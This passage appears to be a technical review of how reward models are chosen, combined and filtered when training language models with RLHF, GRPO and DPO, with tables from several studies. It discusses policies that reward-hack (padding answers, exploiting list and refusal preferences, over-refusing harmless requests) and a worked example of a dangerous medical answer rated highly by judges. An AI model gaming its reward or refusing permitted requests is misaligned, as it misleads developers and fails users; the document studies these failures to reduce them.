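The ranking of two reward models can also change with the length of training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a purpose-trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 on a separate gold standard, then fell to 501 by the end of training at step 460. A policy trained against an off-the-shelf version of the judge had a lower peak but ended higher, at 542.

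### Safety in the finished model

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how replacing the reward model affects a policy's safety. They took a dataset of answers labelled by how harmful they are, reversed some of the labels to imitate careless annotation, and trained reward models on the altered data using different methods of handling the errors. They then used six of these reward models to train two policies by GRPO. An LLM judge decided whether each policy's replies to harmful requests were safe. The table gives the share of safe replies on HarmBench, one of three tests. R² measures how closely a reward model's scores matched the correct labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

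| Method | Reward model's R² | Qwen3-8B policy | Llama 3.1 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.652 | 66.5% | 52.2% |
| FasTEN | 0.733 | 68.9% | 61.1% |
| NDX | 0.757 | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| SelectiveRM | 0.769 | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| TrainRef | 0.771 | 74.9% | 66.7% |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Replacing the worst reward model with the best raised the share of safe replies by 13 to 17 percentage points. The reward model with the higher R² also led to safer replies from both policies on all three tests. R² matched the trained policy's performance far more closely here than in any of the experiments on general quality or reasoning.

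The match may owe a lot to the design. The six reward models share a base model and a dataset, and the policies received the kind of request that the reward models had learned to score. Training lasted only 20 steps, which left little time for reward hacking or for the divergence that Eisenstein and colleagues saw. The match is also less exact when accuracy is measured by average absolute error, on which TrainRef beats CleanRM and FasTEN beats NDX.

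The bigger gap is that the safety scores don't account for over-refusal. Pan and colleagues' judge counted any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%. Some of the 13 to 17 points could come from a general reluctance to answer. To find out, a developer would need to test the policy on harmless prompts, such as those in XSTest.

### Choosing from a leaderboard

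For best-of-n sampling, a developer can reasonably choose the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score. For training, the score is useful for ruling out bad candidates. In Malik and colleagues' runs, every reward model that scored below 45 produced a worse policy than the nine well-matched ones, but above 45 a higher score did not lead to a better policy.

A reward model's accuracy in the relevant domain predicts the trained policy's results better than its overall accuracy does. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes GRPO runs that trained the same Tülu policy with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' results, while their accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. A developer who cares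 about refusals should therefore look at a reward model's safety scores, preferably with harmful and harmless requests scored separately.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" behind a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and prompts, rather than use the reward model itself. When they added the Skywork preference pairs to Tülu's own, the accuracy of their best Tülu-based reward model rose from 81.1% to 89.8% on safety but fell from 62.3% to 57.9% on maths. PPO with a reward model trained on both sets produced a policy that averaged 60.4, about as good as any, while reward models trained on the Skywork pairs alone produced worse policies. The PPO results are averages, so it is unclear whether the policy also became safer and worse at maths.

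Developers should test each remaining reward model in a trial run as long as the real training, since reward hacking may not show up in a shorter one. The evaluator should not have been trained on the same preference data as the reward model. Developers can also count lists, words and refusals during training. Those counts would have revealed the hacks that all five reward models rewarded in Eisenstein and colleagues' study.

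## What does averaging reward models, or taking the lowest score, do to training?

Training a policy requires a single reward for each answer, so a developer with several reward models has to combine their scores. Averaging five reward models mostly prevented the collapse that Eisenstein and colleagues saw under a weak KL penalty. More cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score, also lower the reward when the models disagree. Whether this caution helps depends partly on easily overlooked details, such as where each reward model's zero point is set.

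### Four rules and one pair of answers

Let rⱼ(y) be the score that reward model j gives to answer y, and let J be the number of models. The three rules that produce a combined score are

mean(y) = (1/J) · Σⱼ rⱼ(y)

minimum(y) = the lowest of r₁(y), …, r_J(y)

variance-penalised(y) = mean(y) − λ · (1/J) · Σⱼ (rⱼ(y) − mean(y))²

where the developer sets λ. A majority vote compares two answers directly and chooses y₁ over y₂ if rⱼ(y₁) > rⱼ(y₂) for more than half of the models.

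The mean is easy to exploit if one model makes a large mistake. When one of three models overrates an answer by six points, the mean rises by two. Taking the minimum avoids this inflation as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. The variance penalty lowers the reward because the scores are spread out.

In the earlier example, models A, B and C scored the first answer 7, 2 and 3, and the second 5, 1 and 7. The table applies each rule, with λ = 0.5, to these scores and to two adjusted versions of them. Each cell gives the combined scores of the first and second answers, then the answer the rule prefers.

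| Rule | Original scores | Zero points removed | Zero points removed and scales matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00, 4.33: second | −0.17, 0.17: second | 0.17, −0.17: first |
| Minimum | 2, 1: first | −2, −1: second | −0.5, −0.5: tie |
| Variance penalty | 1.67, 1.22: first | −1.03, −0.69: second | 0.06, −0.28: first |
| Majority vote | 2 to 1: first | 2 to 1: first | 2 to 1: first |

On the original scores, the mean ranks the second answer higher and the other rules rank the first higher, though the variance penalty does so only when λ is above about 0.21. Below that, it gives the same ranking as the mean. The minimum ranks the first answer higher only because B gives both answers their lowest scores, so the scores from A and C have no effect.

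In this example, the second answer would be labelled "chosen" for DPO under the mean, and the first under the variance penalty or the minimum. The KL-penalised objective with β = 1 would multiply the odds of the first answer over the second by 0.72 with the mean, 1.6 with the variance penalty and 2.7 with the minimum.

### Zero points and scales

The second column of results shifts each model's two scores so that they average zero, which turns A's 7 and 5 into +1 and −1. This shouldn't change how the answers rank, since each model's zero is arbitrary for the prompt. The ranking by mean stays the same, because the shift changes both answers' means by the same amount. But the minimum and the variance penalty now rank the second answer higher, so their original rankings came from the zero points.

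Differences in scale also affect the mean, because a model whose margins are usually larger has more influence on it. Suppose that over many other pairs A's margins are usually about 2 points, B's about 1 and C's about 4. Dividing each margin in the example by that model's usual margin turns +2, +1 and −4 into +1, +1 and −1. The average margin changes from −0.33 to +0.33, so the first answer now ranks higher.

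Matching scales by dividing each model's scores by its usual margin can discard useful information, because a model may have wide margins because it tells good answers from bad ones more reliably. The developer also has to decide which pairs to use when calculating the usual margin. If the developer pools safety and mathematics pairs, a model with wide margins on safety and narrow ones on mathematics would have little influence on mathematics.

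The variance penalty also depends on scale in another way, because variance is in squared points. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty, so a value of λ that suits one set of reward models may be far too strong for another.

### Tests against a simulated true reward

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic comparison of these rules in language model training. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward and labeled pairs of answers to general instructions with it. They then trained sets of five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

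In best-of-n sampling, the system chose among up to 12,500 answers. With reward models of 44 million parameters, combining scores by the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty raised the final true reward by about 30% over a single model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong. Reward hacking did not occur with the minimum or the variance penalty, but with the mean, the true reward eventually began to fall when some labels were wrong.

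Percentage gains in a reward model's score depend on where the score's zero lies, so win rates are a better guide to the size of these gains. The table shows how often the true reward model scored an answer obtained with the combined score higher than one obtained with a single reward model when 25% of the labels were wrong.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
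|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain comes from using five models, and the rule for combining them adds little. At 44 million parameters, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all won about 58% of comparisons. The rule matters more in PPO, where the variance penalty beat the mean by seven or eight points.

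Without a KL penalty, no rule for combining scores fully prevented reward hacking in PPO. A small penalty (coefficient 0.01) was enough when training used the minimum score or penalized variance, and it didn't noticeably reduce true reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final score was lower.

During PPO with wrong labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean and about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalised score. Coste and colleagues take the smaller rise as a sign that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting individual models. It shows that the policy avoided answers the models disagreed on, but the penalty trains the policy to do that, so it is not separate evidence that the answers were better.

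Their sample answers suggest that the benefit is limited. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on one reward model repeated the same sentences about a "major hub" until it ran out of space. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty wrote more varied text, but placed Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre. Five small reward models that cannot check a distance will not disagree about it, so no rule for combining their scores would help.

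The wrong labels in these experiments were also random. Real annotators make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, and all five models would learn them. Coste and colleagues did not test reasoning or safety separately.

Running five reward models during training takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared using the lowest score from three separate reward models with using the lowest from three output layers on one shared network. On similar instructions, the resulting policies scored about the same on a larger reward model, and both methods avoided the decline that a single reward model produced. This may mean that sharing a network loses little, or that three separate models with the same pretraining were never very different from one another.

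### Safety and reasoning under each rule

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give results by domain. They trained five reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured the accuracy of each rule on RewardBench. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. An LLM judge compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The last column gives the highest win rate each policy reached.

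| Reward | Safety accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Highest win rate in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 75.3% | 94.0% | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 78.6% | 96.4% | 47.0% |
| Minimum of five | 73.9% | 94.2% | 50.3% |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 76.0% | 96.4% | 47.8% |

Averaging the scores improves on a single model in both safety and reasoning. Taking the lowest score gains almost nothing on reasoning and does slightly worse than a single model on safety. Differences in the models' zero points may explain this. If the same model gives the lowest score to both answers, the minimum reproduces that model's preference and gains nothing from the other four. If different models give the two lowest scores, the minimum compares scores that have different zero points. Across the ten output layers that Banerjee and colleagues tested, scores for the two answers rose and fell together almost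 perfectly on reasoning and less so on safety, so the two lowest scores probably come from different models more often on safety.

The order reverses after training. The minimum, which has the lowest safety accuracy of the four, has the highest win rate, and the mean, which has the highest safety accuracy, has the lowest win rate. The win rates differ by only about three points, and the judge measured general quality, so this is a poor basis for preferring the minimum. All three combined rewards delayed the decline, with their policies peaking at step 896, compared with step 640 for the single reward model.

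Sun and colleagues also trained a single reward model that outputs an average and a spread for each answer. They lowered an answer's reward according to how much its distribution overlapped with those of other answers. The resulting policy peaked at 54.7%, higher than the policies trained with any of the five-model rewards.

### From a score to a distribution

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives several of these rules from one formula. The researchers replace the score for an answer with a probability distribution over possible scores, and ask which single number should represent that distribution when the policy trains under a KL penalty. They consider two principles for choosing the number, which give opposite answers.

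The first is Bayesian. For a known score r, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of an answer by e^(r/β). If r is uncertain, the developer can average that multiplier over the distribution and convert the result back to a score:

effective reward = β · log E[e^(r/β)]

The second is robust. An imaginary adversary replaces the distribution with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice weights each possible score by e^(−r/β), and the result is

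effective reward = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

For a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², the expected value of e^(tr) is e^(tμ + t²σ²/2). Setting t = 1/β in the first formula and t = −1/β in the second gives

Bayesian: μ + σ² / (2β)

robust: μ − σ² / (2β)

In the robust case, uncertainty lowers the effective reward. The adversary reduces the average by σ²/β, and the KL penalty adds back σ²/(2β), so the net reduction is σ²/(2β). In the Bayesian case, uncertainty raises the effective reward, because the multiplier e^(r/β) grows so fast that a chance of a high score outweighs an equal chance of a low one.

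With β = 0.5, an answer with an average score of 2 and a variance of 1 has an effective reward of 3 under the Bayesian principle and 1 under the robust one. It would therefore beat an answer known to score 2.5 under the Bayesian principle but lose to it under the robust one. A variance penalty thus comes from wanting protection against the worst case, not from taking uncertainty into account. A developer who maximises the expected value of the usual objective gets μ with no variance term, because that objective is linear in the score.

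The robust formula contains the familiar rules as special cases. The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary can change less, and approaches the lowest score as β shrinks towards zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The formula is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the choice of reward mattered little under a strong KL penalty.

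With only a few reward models, the bell-curve version can be too cautious. For the original example scores and β = 1, the exact robust formula gives 2.78 for the first answer and 2.08 for the second. The bell-curve version gives 1.67 and 1.22, and 1.67 is lower than all three models' scores for the first answer. The variance is also hard to estimate. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an estimate from five models has a typical error of 71%.

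Hahami and colleagues recommend λ = 1/(2β) as a default instead of tuning λ by trial and error, but they ran no training experiments. For the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, the formula gives λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used. Hahami and colleagues allow the adversary's β to differ from the policy's, which could remove that difference, but the developer would then have to tune a constant again.

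*RVPO* (2026) applies the same robust formula to GRPO, with k in place of 1/β. It first normalises each reward separately within the group of answers, which removes differences in zero point and scale. In the two-answer example, every model's scores become +1 and −1. The plain minimum is then −1 for both answers, so they tie. The softened version with k = 1 gives −0.14 for the first answer and −0.66 for the second, so the first ranks higher. RVPO was designed to combine rewards for different goals, so it is not evidence about several models trained for the same goal.

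### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues use disagreement among reward models to control how far the policy moves on each answer, to reduce the risk that training lowers the policy's true reward.

They begin with an example of three possible answers, which the starting policy chooses equally often. The answer with the lowest true reward also has the least certain score, so it sometimes looks like the best. Over 1,000 random draws of the scores, a policy that ignored the uncertainty ended below its starting point 39% of the time. For a policy that took it into account, the figure was 0.15%. (That would be one and a half draws out of 1,000, so it presumably comes from a fitted curve.)

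The method limits the policy's movement by a weighted distance. If d(y) is the change in the probability of answer y, the sum of σ²(y) · d(y)² must stay below a fixed limit, so moving on an uncertain answer uses up more of the allowance. The changes must also add up to zero. The best change within these limits is proportional to

(R(y) − c) / σ²(y)

where R(y) is the score and c is the average score for the prompt, with each answer weighted by 1/σ². Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no other distance of this kind gives a lower risk.

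Suppose three answers have scores of 3, 2.5 and 0 and variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting the ordinary average gives +1.17, +0.67 and −1.83, so training would favour the first answer most. The formula gives +0.42, +4.79 and −5.21, which strongly favours the second. Dividing by the variance weakens the training signal for uncertain answers, whether their scores are high or low. Training therefore discourages an uncertain answer with a low score less, whereas a variance penalty would discourage it more.

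The guarantee assumes that each score is the true reward plus an error drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Errors on different answers may be correlated, but the reward models must be right on average about every answer, so the guarantee doesn't cover the shared errors discussed earlier. If every model overrates lists, their scores for a list may be close together, and the small variance would make the method push the policy harder towards that list.

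The proof also requires steps so small that no answer's probability reaches zero. An answer of a few hundred words is so improbable that the permitted step would be too small for a computer to represent. In real training, Banerjee and colleagues therefore keep the usual KL penalty and replace the reward with the formula above, so the proof's guarantee no longer applies. They compute the variance from the raw scores, so it includes differences in the models' zero points.

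The experiments with this version used PPO on general instructions, with twenty output layers on one small Llama network. Each run took its reward from one output layer and its variance from the other nineteen. The table gives the share of runs in which the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ended up no better than it started, as scored by a separate reward model.

| Reward in PPO | KL limit 0.5 | KL limit 2 | KL limit 8 |
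|---|---|---|---|
| One output layer's score | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Score minus 0.1 × variance | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Centred score divided by variance | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

The variance penalty made almost no difference, but dividing by the variance cut the risk by a factor of 4 to 14. On a smaller policy, Pythia-1.4B, the benefit was negligible at the tightest limit, but at the loosest limit the risk fell from 37.8% to 24.7%.

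These results have several weaknesses. The output layers chose the better answer in only 58.6% of held-out pairs, so the reward was poor. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with five output layers, the risk for plain PPO at the tightest limit rose from 27.7% to 48.2%, although plain PPO does not use the variance. The figures evidently depend heavily on which output layers are included. They did not train a policy on the mean of the twenty output layers' scores, the obvious alternative for a developer who already has them. The table counts how often a policy got worse, so it doesn't show how much improvement the cautious policies lost.

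### When a group's answers score almost alike

Averaging reward models does little for GRPO when a group's answers are about equally good, because GRPO divides by the spread of their scores.

Suppose each reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the true quality of a group's answers has a standard deviation of 1, errors account for 20% of the variance in one model's scores. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces that to about 5%. But if all the answers are equally good, the scores differ only because of errors. Averaging shrinks their standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.22, but GRPO then divides by 0.22, which rescales it to 1, the same as with one model. The policy is therefore trained on noise just as strongly with five models as with one.

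Under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the noise would stay at 0.22. Averaging reward models is therefore more useful with this variant, at least on prompts where the policy's answers hardly differ.

A general penalty for uncertainty can also have no effect in GRPO. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers an adversary that changes the reward model's output layer to minimize a group's total advantage. The advantages add up to zero whatever the layer's weights, so the adversary can't lower the total and the method gives no protection. To influence GRPO, the penalty has to differ between answers in the same group.

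Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a way to do that. Their reward model predicts a range for each answer's score as well as a middle value. They use labelled answers held back from training to set the width of the ranges so that about 90% contain the labelled score. The width gives a noise variance nᵢ for answer i. They then estimate how much of the group's variance is real:

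signal variance s² = group variance − average noise variance, or a tiny positive number if the result is negative

and replace the GRPO advantage with

s² / (s² + nᵢ) × (score − group mean) / s

If noise explains all of the group's variance, s² and the advantages are both close to zero. If the group variance is 1 and every answer has a noise variance of 0.9, the advantages shrink to about a third of their usual size. With a noise variance of 0.2, they shrink to about nine-tenths.

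In Pan and colleagues' main example, a user asks for a "brief and practical tip". A good short answer scores 8 and a long one full of buzzwords scores 20, with an average of 9 across the group of four answers. GRPO gives the long answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. The good answer is below zero because the outlier has raised the average. Pan and colleagues blame the standardisation for amplifying the outlier, but dividing by the standard deviation affects all four answers equally and limits the outlier, since no advantage in a group of four can exceed 1.73.

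Their formula stops the policy from learning to imitate the long answer, because that answer's wide range brings its advantage close to zero. But the formula still subtracts the ordinary group mean of 9, so training continues to discourage the good answer. Banerjee and colleagues' weighted average would give the long answer little weight. The other three answers average 5.3, and the good answer would have a positive advantage relative to that average.

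Pan and colleagues' abstract reports less reward hacking, but they trained no policy. They measured how well the reward model predicted labelled scores on the half of the test answers where its uncertainty was lowest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labelled for severity of harm, its average squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best other method and 0.110 for an ensemble of separately trained models. The improvement was much smaller on two datasets that rate general answer quality, where the error fell from 0.396 to 0.387 and from 0.403 to 0.383.

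The method seems good at identifying which harm scores to trust. But each method chose its own most certain half, so the methods were compared on different sets of answers, and a method can do well by being certain about easy cases. The ranges are reliable only for answers like the labelled ones, and, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, a policy moves away from those during training.

### When caution costs useful behaviour

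Reward models can disagree about unfamiliar answers that exploit an error in the reward, but also about good ones, such as a correct proof that takes an unusual approach. Averaging the scores or taking the lowest doesn't distinguish between the two, because both methods use only the scores.

Banerjee and colleagues' simulations show that penalizing uncertainty can make training worse. With 50 possible answers and errors that average zero, ignoring uncertainty left the policy worse than it started in 16% of cases. A variance penalty with λ = 1 raised that to 29%. When errors average zero, the score is already the best guess at the true reward, so subtracting a penalty biases it against uncertain answers. The penalty makes more sense when the policy has already learned to favor overrated answers. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules and found no clear winner, and they likewise argue that no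 single rule is right for every kind of error.

Too strong a penalty can stop the policy from learning. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with their own reward model, a penalty weight of 10 worked best, but with a weight of 50 the policy did not converge.

If one reward model leans towards helping and another towards refusing, and their scores are on a common scale, cautious rules such as taking the lowest score may favour a compromise between the two.

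| Answer | First model | Second model | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Refusal | −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Vague partial answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean scores full help and refusal equally and ranks the vague answer last. The minimum ranks the vague answer first, as does a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, because neither model gives it a very low score. If the two models scored the answers to every request this way, a policy trained on the minimum would learn to answer both harmless and dangerous requests vaguely. None of the experiments above tested this.

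Penalising uncertainty in the reward does not always make the policy more cautious. Sun and colleagues give two examples of harmless requests that a policy trained on an ordinary reward model refused but one trained on their uncertainty-penalised reward answered. Over-refusal was evidently a form of reward hacking in these cases, though two chosen examples can't show how common it was. In mathematics, a developer can measure the harm from an uncertainty penalty directly by using a verifier to count the correct answers that the penalty pushes below the group average.

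## Should training discard the cases on which reward models disagree?

A developer can leave disputed answers out of training instead of using their average or lowest score as the reward. In the most detailed test, training with two LLM judges and discarding the answers they disagreed on produced a better policy for health questions than training with any single judge. But each result comes from a single training run, and runs seem to vary a lot. Discarding can also make the policy less safe, because a discarded answer may be one that only one judge correctly flagged as dangerous.

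### Five judges with the same rubric

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO on medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, which an LLM judge used to give each answer one overall rating. They repeated the training with five judges and kept everything else the same. They tested the policies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, a test of health advice, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The lengths in the table come from a subset of 1,000 prompts, on which they limited answers to about 4,000 characters.

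| Judge used in training | HealthBench score | Average characters | Answers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 | 1,610 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 3,016 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | not reported | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | 4,742 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 4,260 | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 3,869 | 43% |

The choice of judge made a difference of 0.043, slightly more than the gain from training with the weakest judge. Much of the added length seems to be reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run, the answers became half as long and the score on the subset rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

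The judges also had different strengths. For example, the policy trained with DeepSeek as the judge did better on communication and emergency referrals than the one trained with GPT-4o-mini, but worse on expressing uncertainty. Training with both judges might therefore produce a better policy than training with either alone.

### How a disputed answer loses its effect

For each answer, Liu and colleagues measure disagreement in score as

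d = (highest rating − lowest rating) / (L − 1)

where L is the top of a rating scale that starts at 1. If d is above a threshold τ, the answer counts as disputed. On a scale from 1 to 5, τ = 0.30 means a gap of more than 1.2 points.

They replace the reward of a disputed answer with r̄, the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. If m of the n answers are undisputed, the rewards now add up to

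m · r̄ + (n − m) · r̄ = n · r̄

so the mean of the whole group is also r̄. The disputed answer's advantage is then (r̄ − r̄) / standard deviation, which is zero. For example, if three undisputed answers have rewards of 4, 3 and 2, a disputed answer gets a reward of 3, the group mean is 3, and training pushes the disputed answer neither up nor down. Setting its reward to zero would have been a heavy penalty instead. The result is the same under Dr. GRPO, because the numerator is already zero.

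Liu and colleagues' best method also uses each judge's confidence. An LLM judge assigns a probability p(k) to each possible rating k, and normally only the most likely rating counts. This method instead uses the average rating, Σ k · p(k), and weights each judge by 1 / (1 + variance) when combining them. A judge that is evenly split between 4 and 5 has an average of 4.5, a variance of 0.25 and a weight of 0.8, while a judge that puts all its probability on one rating has a weight of 1.

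| Judges | Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Single rating | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain mean, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence-weighted mean | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence-weighted mean, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Plain mean, disputed answers dropped | 0.295 |

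The plain mean of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most raised the plain mean's score by 0.040 and the confidence-weighted mean's score by 0.034. Liu and colleagues conclude that dropping disputed answers matters more than any other part of their method.

Two of their other results fit that conclusion poorly. When DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini both gave whole-number ratings, the policy scored 0.295 even with disputed answers dropped, well below its score with either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only identified disputed answers, the score rose from 0.339 to just 0.342.

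### How much do the runs vary?

The clearest reason for doubt is a test of different thresholds, which used Gemini, DeepSeek and the 1,000-prompt subset.

| Threshold τ | Answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Dropping the most disputed 2% of answers lowered the score by 0.041, while dropping 5% raised it by 0.016. There is no obvious reason why removing a few extreme cases would do harm if removing more helps. The simplest explanation is that the score varies a good deal between training runs.

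The definition of d supports this. These two judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so d can only be a multiple of 1/9. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 are therefore equivalent, since both drop answers whose ratings differ by three points or more. Yet the runs using these two thresholds differed by 0.029, nearly twice the gain credited to dropping answers.

A small change to the confidence weights had an even larger effect. When Liu and colleagues weighted each judge by the probability of its most likely rating, the score on the subset fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained policy's score. But the two sets of weights often give similar rewards. For example, if one judge is evenly split between 4 and 5 and the other is certain of 4, the combined rating is 4.22 with the original weights and 4.17 with the new ones.

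The paper's confidence intervals for HealthBench don't cover this kind of variation, because they come from resampling the test prompts, not from repeating the training. For their best method, Liu and colleagues chose the threshold on half of the prompts and confirmed the score on the other half. They tested the same trained policy on both halves, so the check shows that this policy is good but not that the rule would produce a similar one if training were repeated.

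They did repeat the training on science questions, with five random seeds per method. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. The difference is not statistically significant and amounts to less than one of the 99 test questions. The results on the other 99 questions are somewhat more encouraging, with all four thresholds scoring higher (0.356 to 0.380) than dropping no cases (0.349).

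On HealthBench, the grader was also one of the training judges, so Liu and colleagues graded the same answers again with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. The best combination still led, scoring 0.355 against 0.332 for DeepSeek alone, but the plain mean with disputed answers dropped fell to 0.322, below DeepSeek. So the best combination produced a good policy, but there is much less evidence that dropping disputed answers was the reason. Repeating the HealthBench runs with several seeds would be cheap, since each run costs less than $5 in judge fees.

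### Dropping disputed preference data

DPO has no reward to replace, so a developer has to drop whole preference pairs. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a Llama-based reward model to score the answers in five public DPO datasets. In four of the five, the rejected answer scored higher than the chosen one in 20 to 30% of pairs. They trained a Llama and a Qwen policy on each dataset, with and without those pairs. In all ten comparisons, the average score on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code was 0.5 to 1.5 points higher without them.

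The disagreement here is between a reward model and an existing label. Removing the pairs on which they disagree can make the remaining labels more accurate. Suppose the labels and the reward model are each right on 85% of pairs and make independent mistakes. They then disagree on 25.5% of pairs. Half of those pairs were labeled correctly, so the filter discards a lot of good data, but it raises the share of correct labels from 85% to 97%.

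The filter works less well when the mistakes are shared. If the reward model makes the same mistake on half of the wrongly labelled pairs, only 91% of the remaining labels are correct. In either case, every wrong label that survives is one the reward model also got wrong. Afrin and Shihab similarly object that disagreement filtering can remove difficult cases and keep the confidently wrong ones that do the most harm in training.

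Filtering can also leave some tasks underrepresented. When Djuhera and colleagues merged the five datasets and applied only this filter, the Llama and Qwen policies scored about two points lower than policies trained on the best existing dataset, and the Llama policy's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 22.7% to 13.8%. For their final mixture, they also selected well-written prompts and restored some underrepresented tasks. Policies trained on this mixture scored 2.1 and 2.5 points higher than those trained on the best existing dataset.

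None of the 14 tests measures how a policy handles harmful requests. A reward model that tends to score helpful responses above refusals would contradict many labels that favour refusal, and this filter would remove those cases. Lambert and colleagues link the lower safety accuracy of one version of Zephyr to a similar loss of refusals.

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) filter far more strictly. Three copies of Qwen3-8B rated answers from 1 to 10, one copy for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. If the three ratings were close together, an answer counted as good when all were at least 7 and as bad when all were 4 or lower. Of 54,236 answers from Mistral-7B, 1,871 (3.45%) passed the filter.

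They trained the policy with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Training on the filtered answers raised its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general quality, from 7.41 to 7.50, while KTO on 20,000 ordinary examples lowered it to 7.25. DPO on 742 preference pairs from the filtered answers gave 7.35, better than DPO on 10,000 ordinary pairs (7.08) but below the original model. With a Llama policy, the filtered data lowered the score slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80.

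The Mistral policy's mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness rating may have penalised long derivations and that the data contained few mathematical prompts. They did not measure safety.

Agreement may also explain less of the gain than the method's name suggests. The median variance among the three ratings was zero, so the evaluators gave identical ratings to at least half of the answers. Only 3.45% of answers passed the filter, so it must have discarded at least 46% of all answers because their ratings were middling, even though the evaluators agreed on them. The policy may have improved mainly because it learned from clearly good and clearly bad examples.

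### When one judge is right

The main objection to dropping disputed answers, which Liu and colleagues raise themselves, is that one judge may have correctly flagged a safety problem the others missed.

Suppose a user asks which painkillers are safe to combine, and the policy writes four answers. Three are safe but differ in quality. The fourth is fluent and detailed but recommends a dangerous dose. Two judges miss the mistake and rate the answer 5, and the third rates it 1. The table gives each answer's GRPO advantage under three rules.

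| Answer | Ratings | Mean | Disputed answers dropped | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and good | 4, 4, 4 | +1.09 | +1.41 | +1.34 |
| Safe and fair | 3, 3, 3 | −0.22 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Safe and poor | 2, 2, 2 | −1.53 | −1.41 | −0.45 |
| Dangerous | 5, 5, 1 | +0.65 | 0 | −1.34 |

Averaging the reward models' ratings encourages the dangerous answer, and a majority vote would rank it first. Discarding the case is safer than either, but the policy then learns nothing from the one model that correctly rated the answer low. Of these options, only using the lowest rating as the reward discourages the answer.

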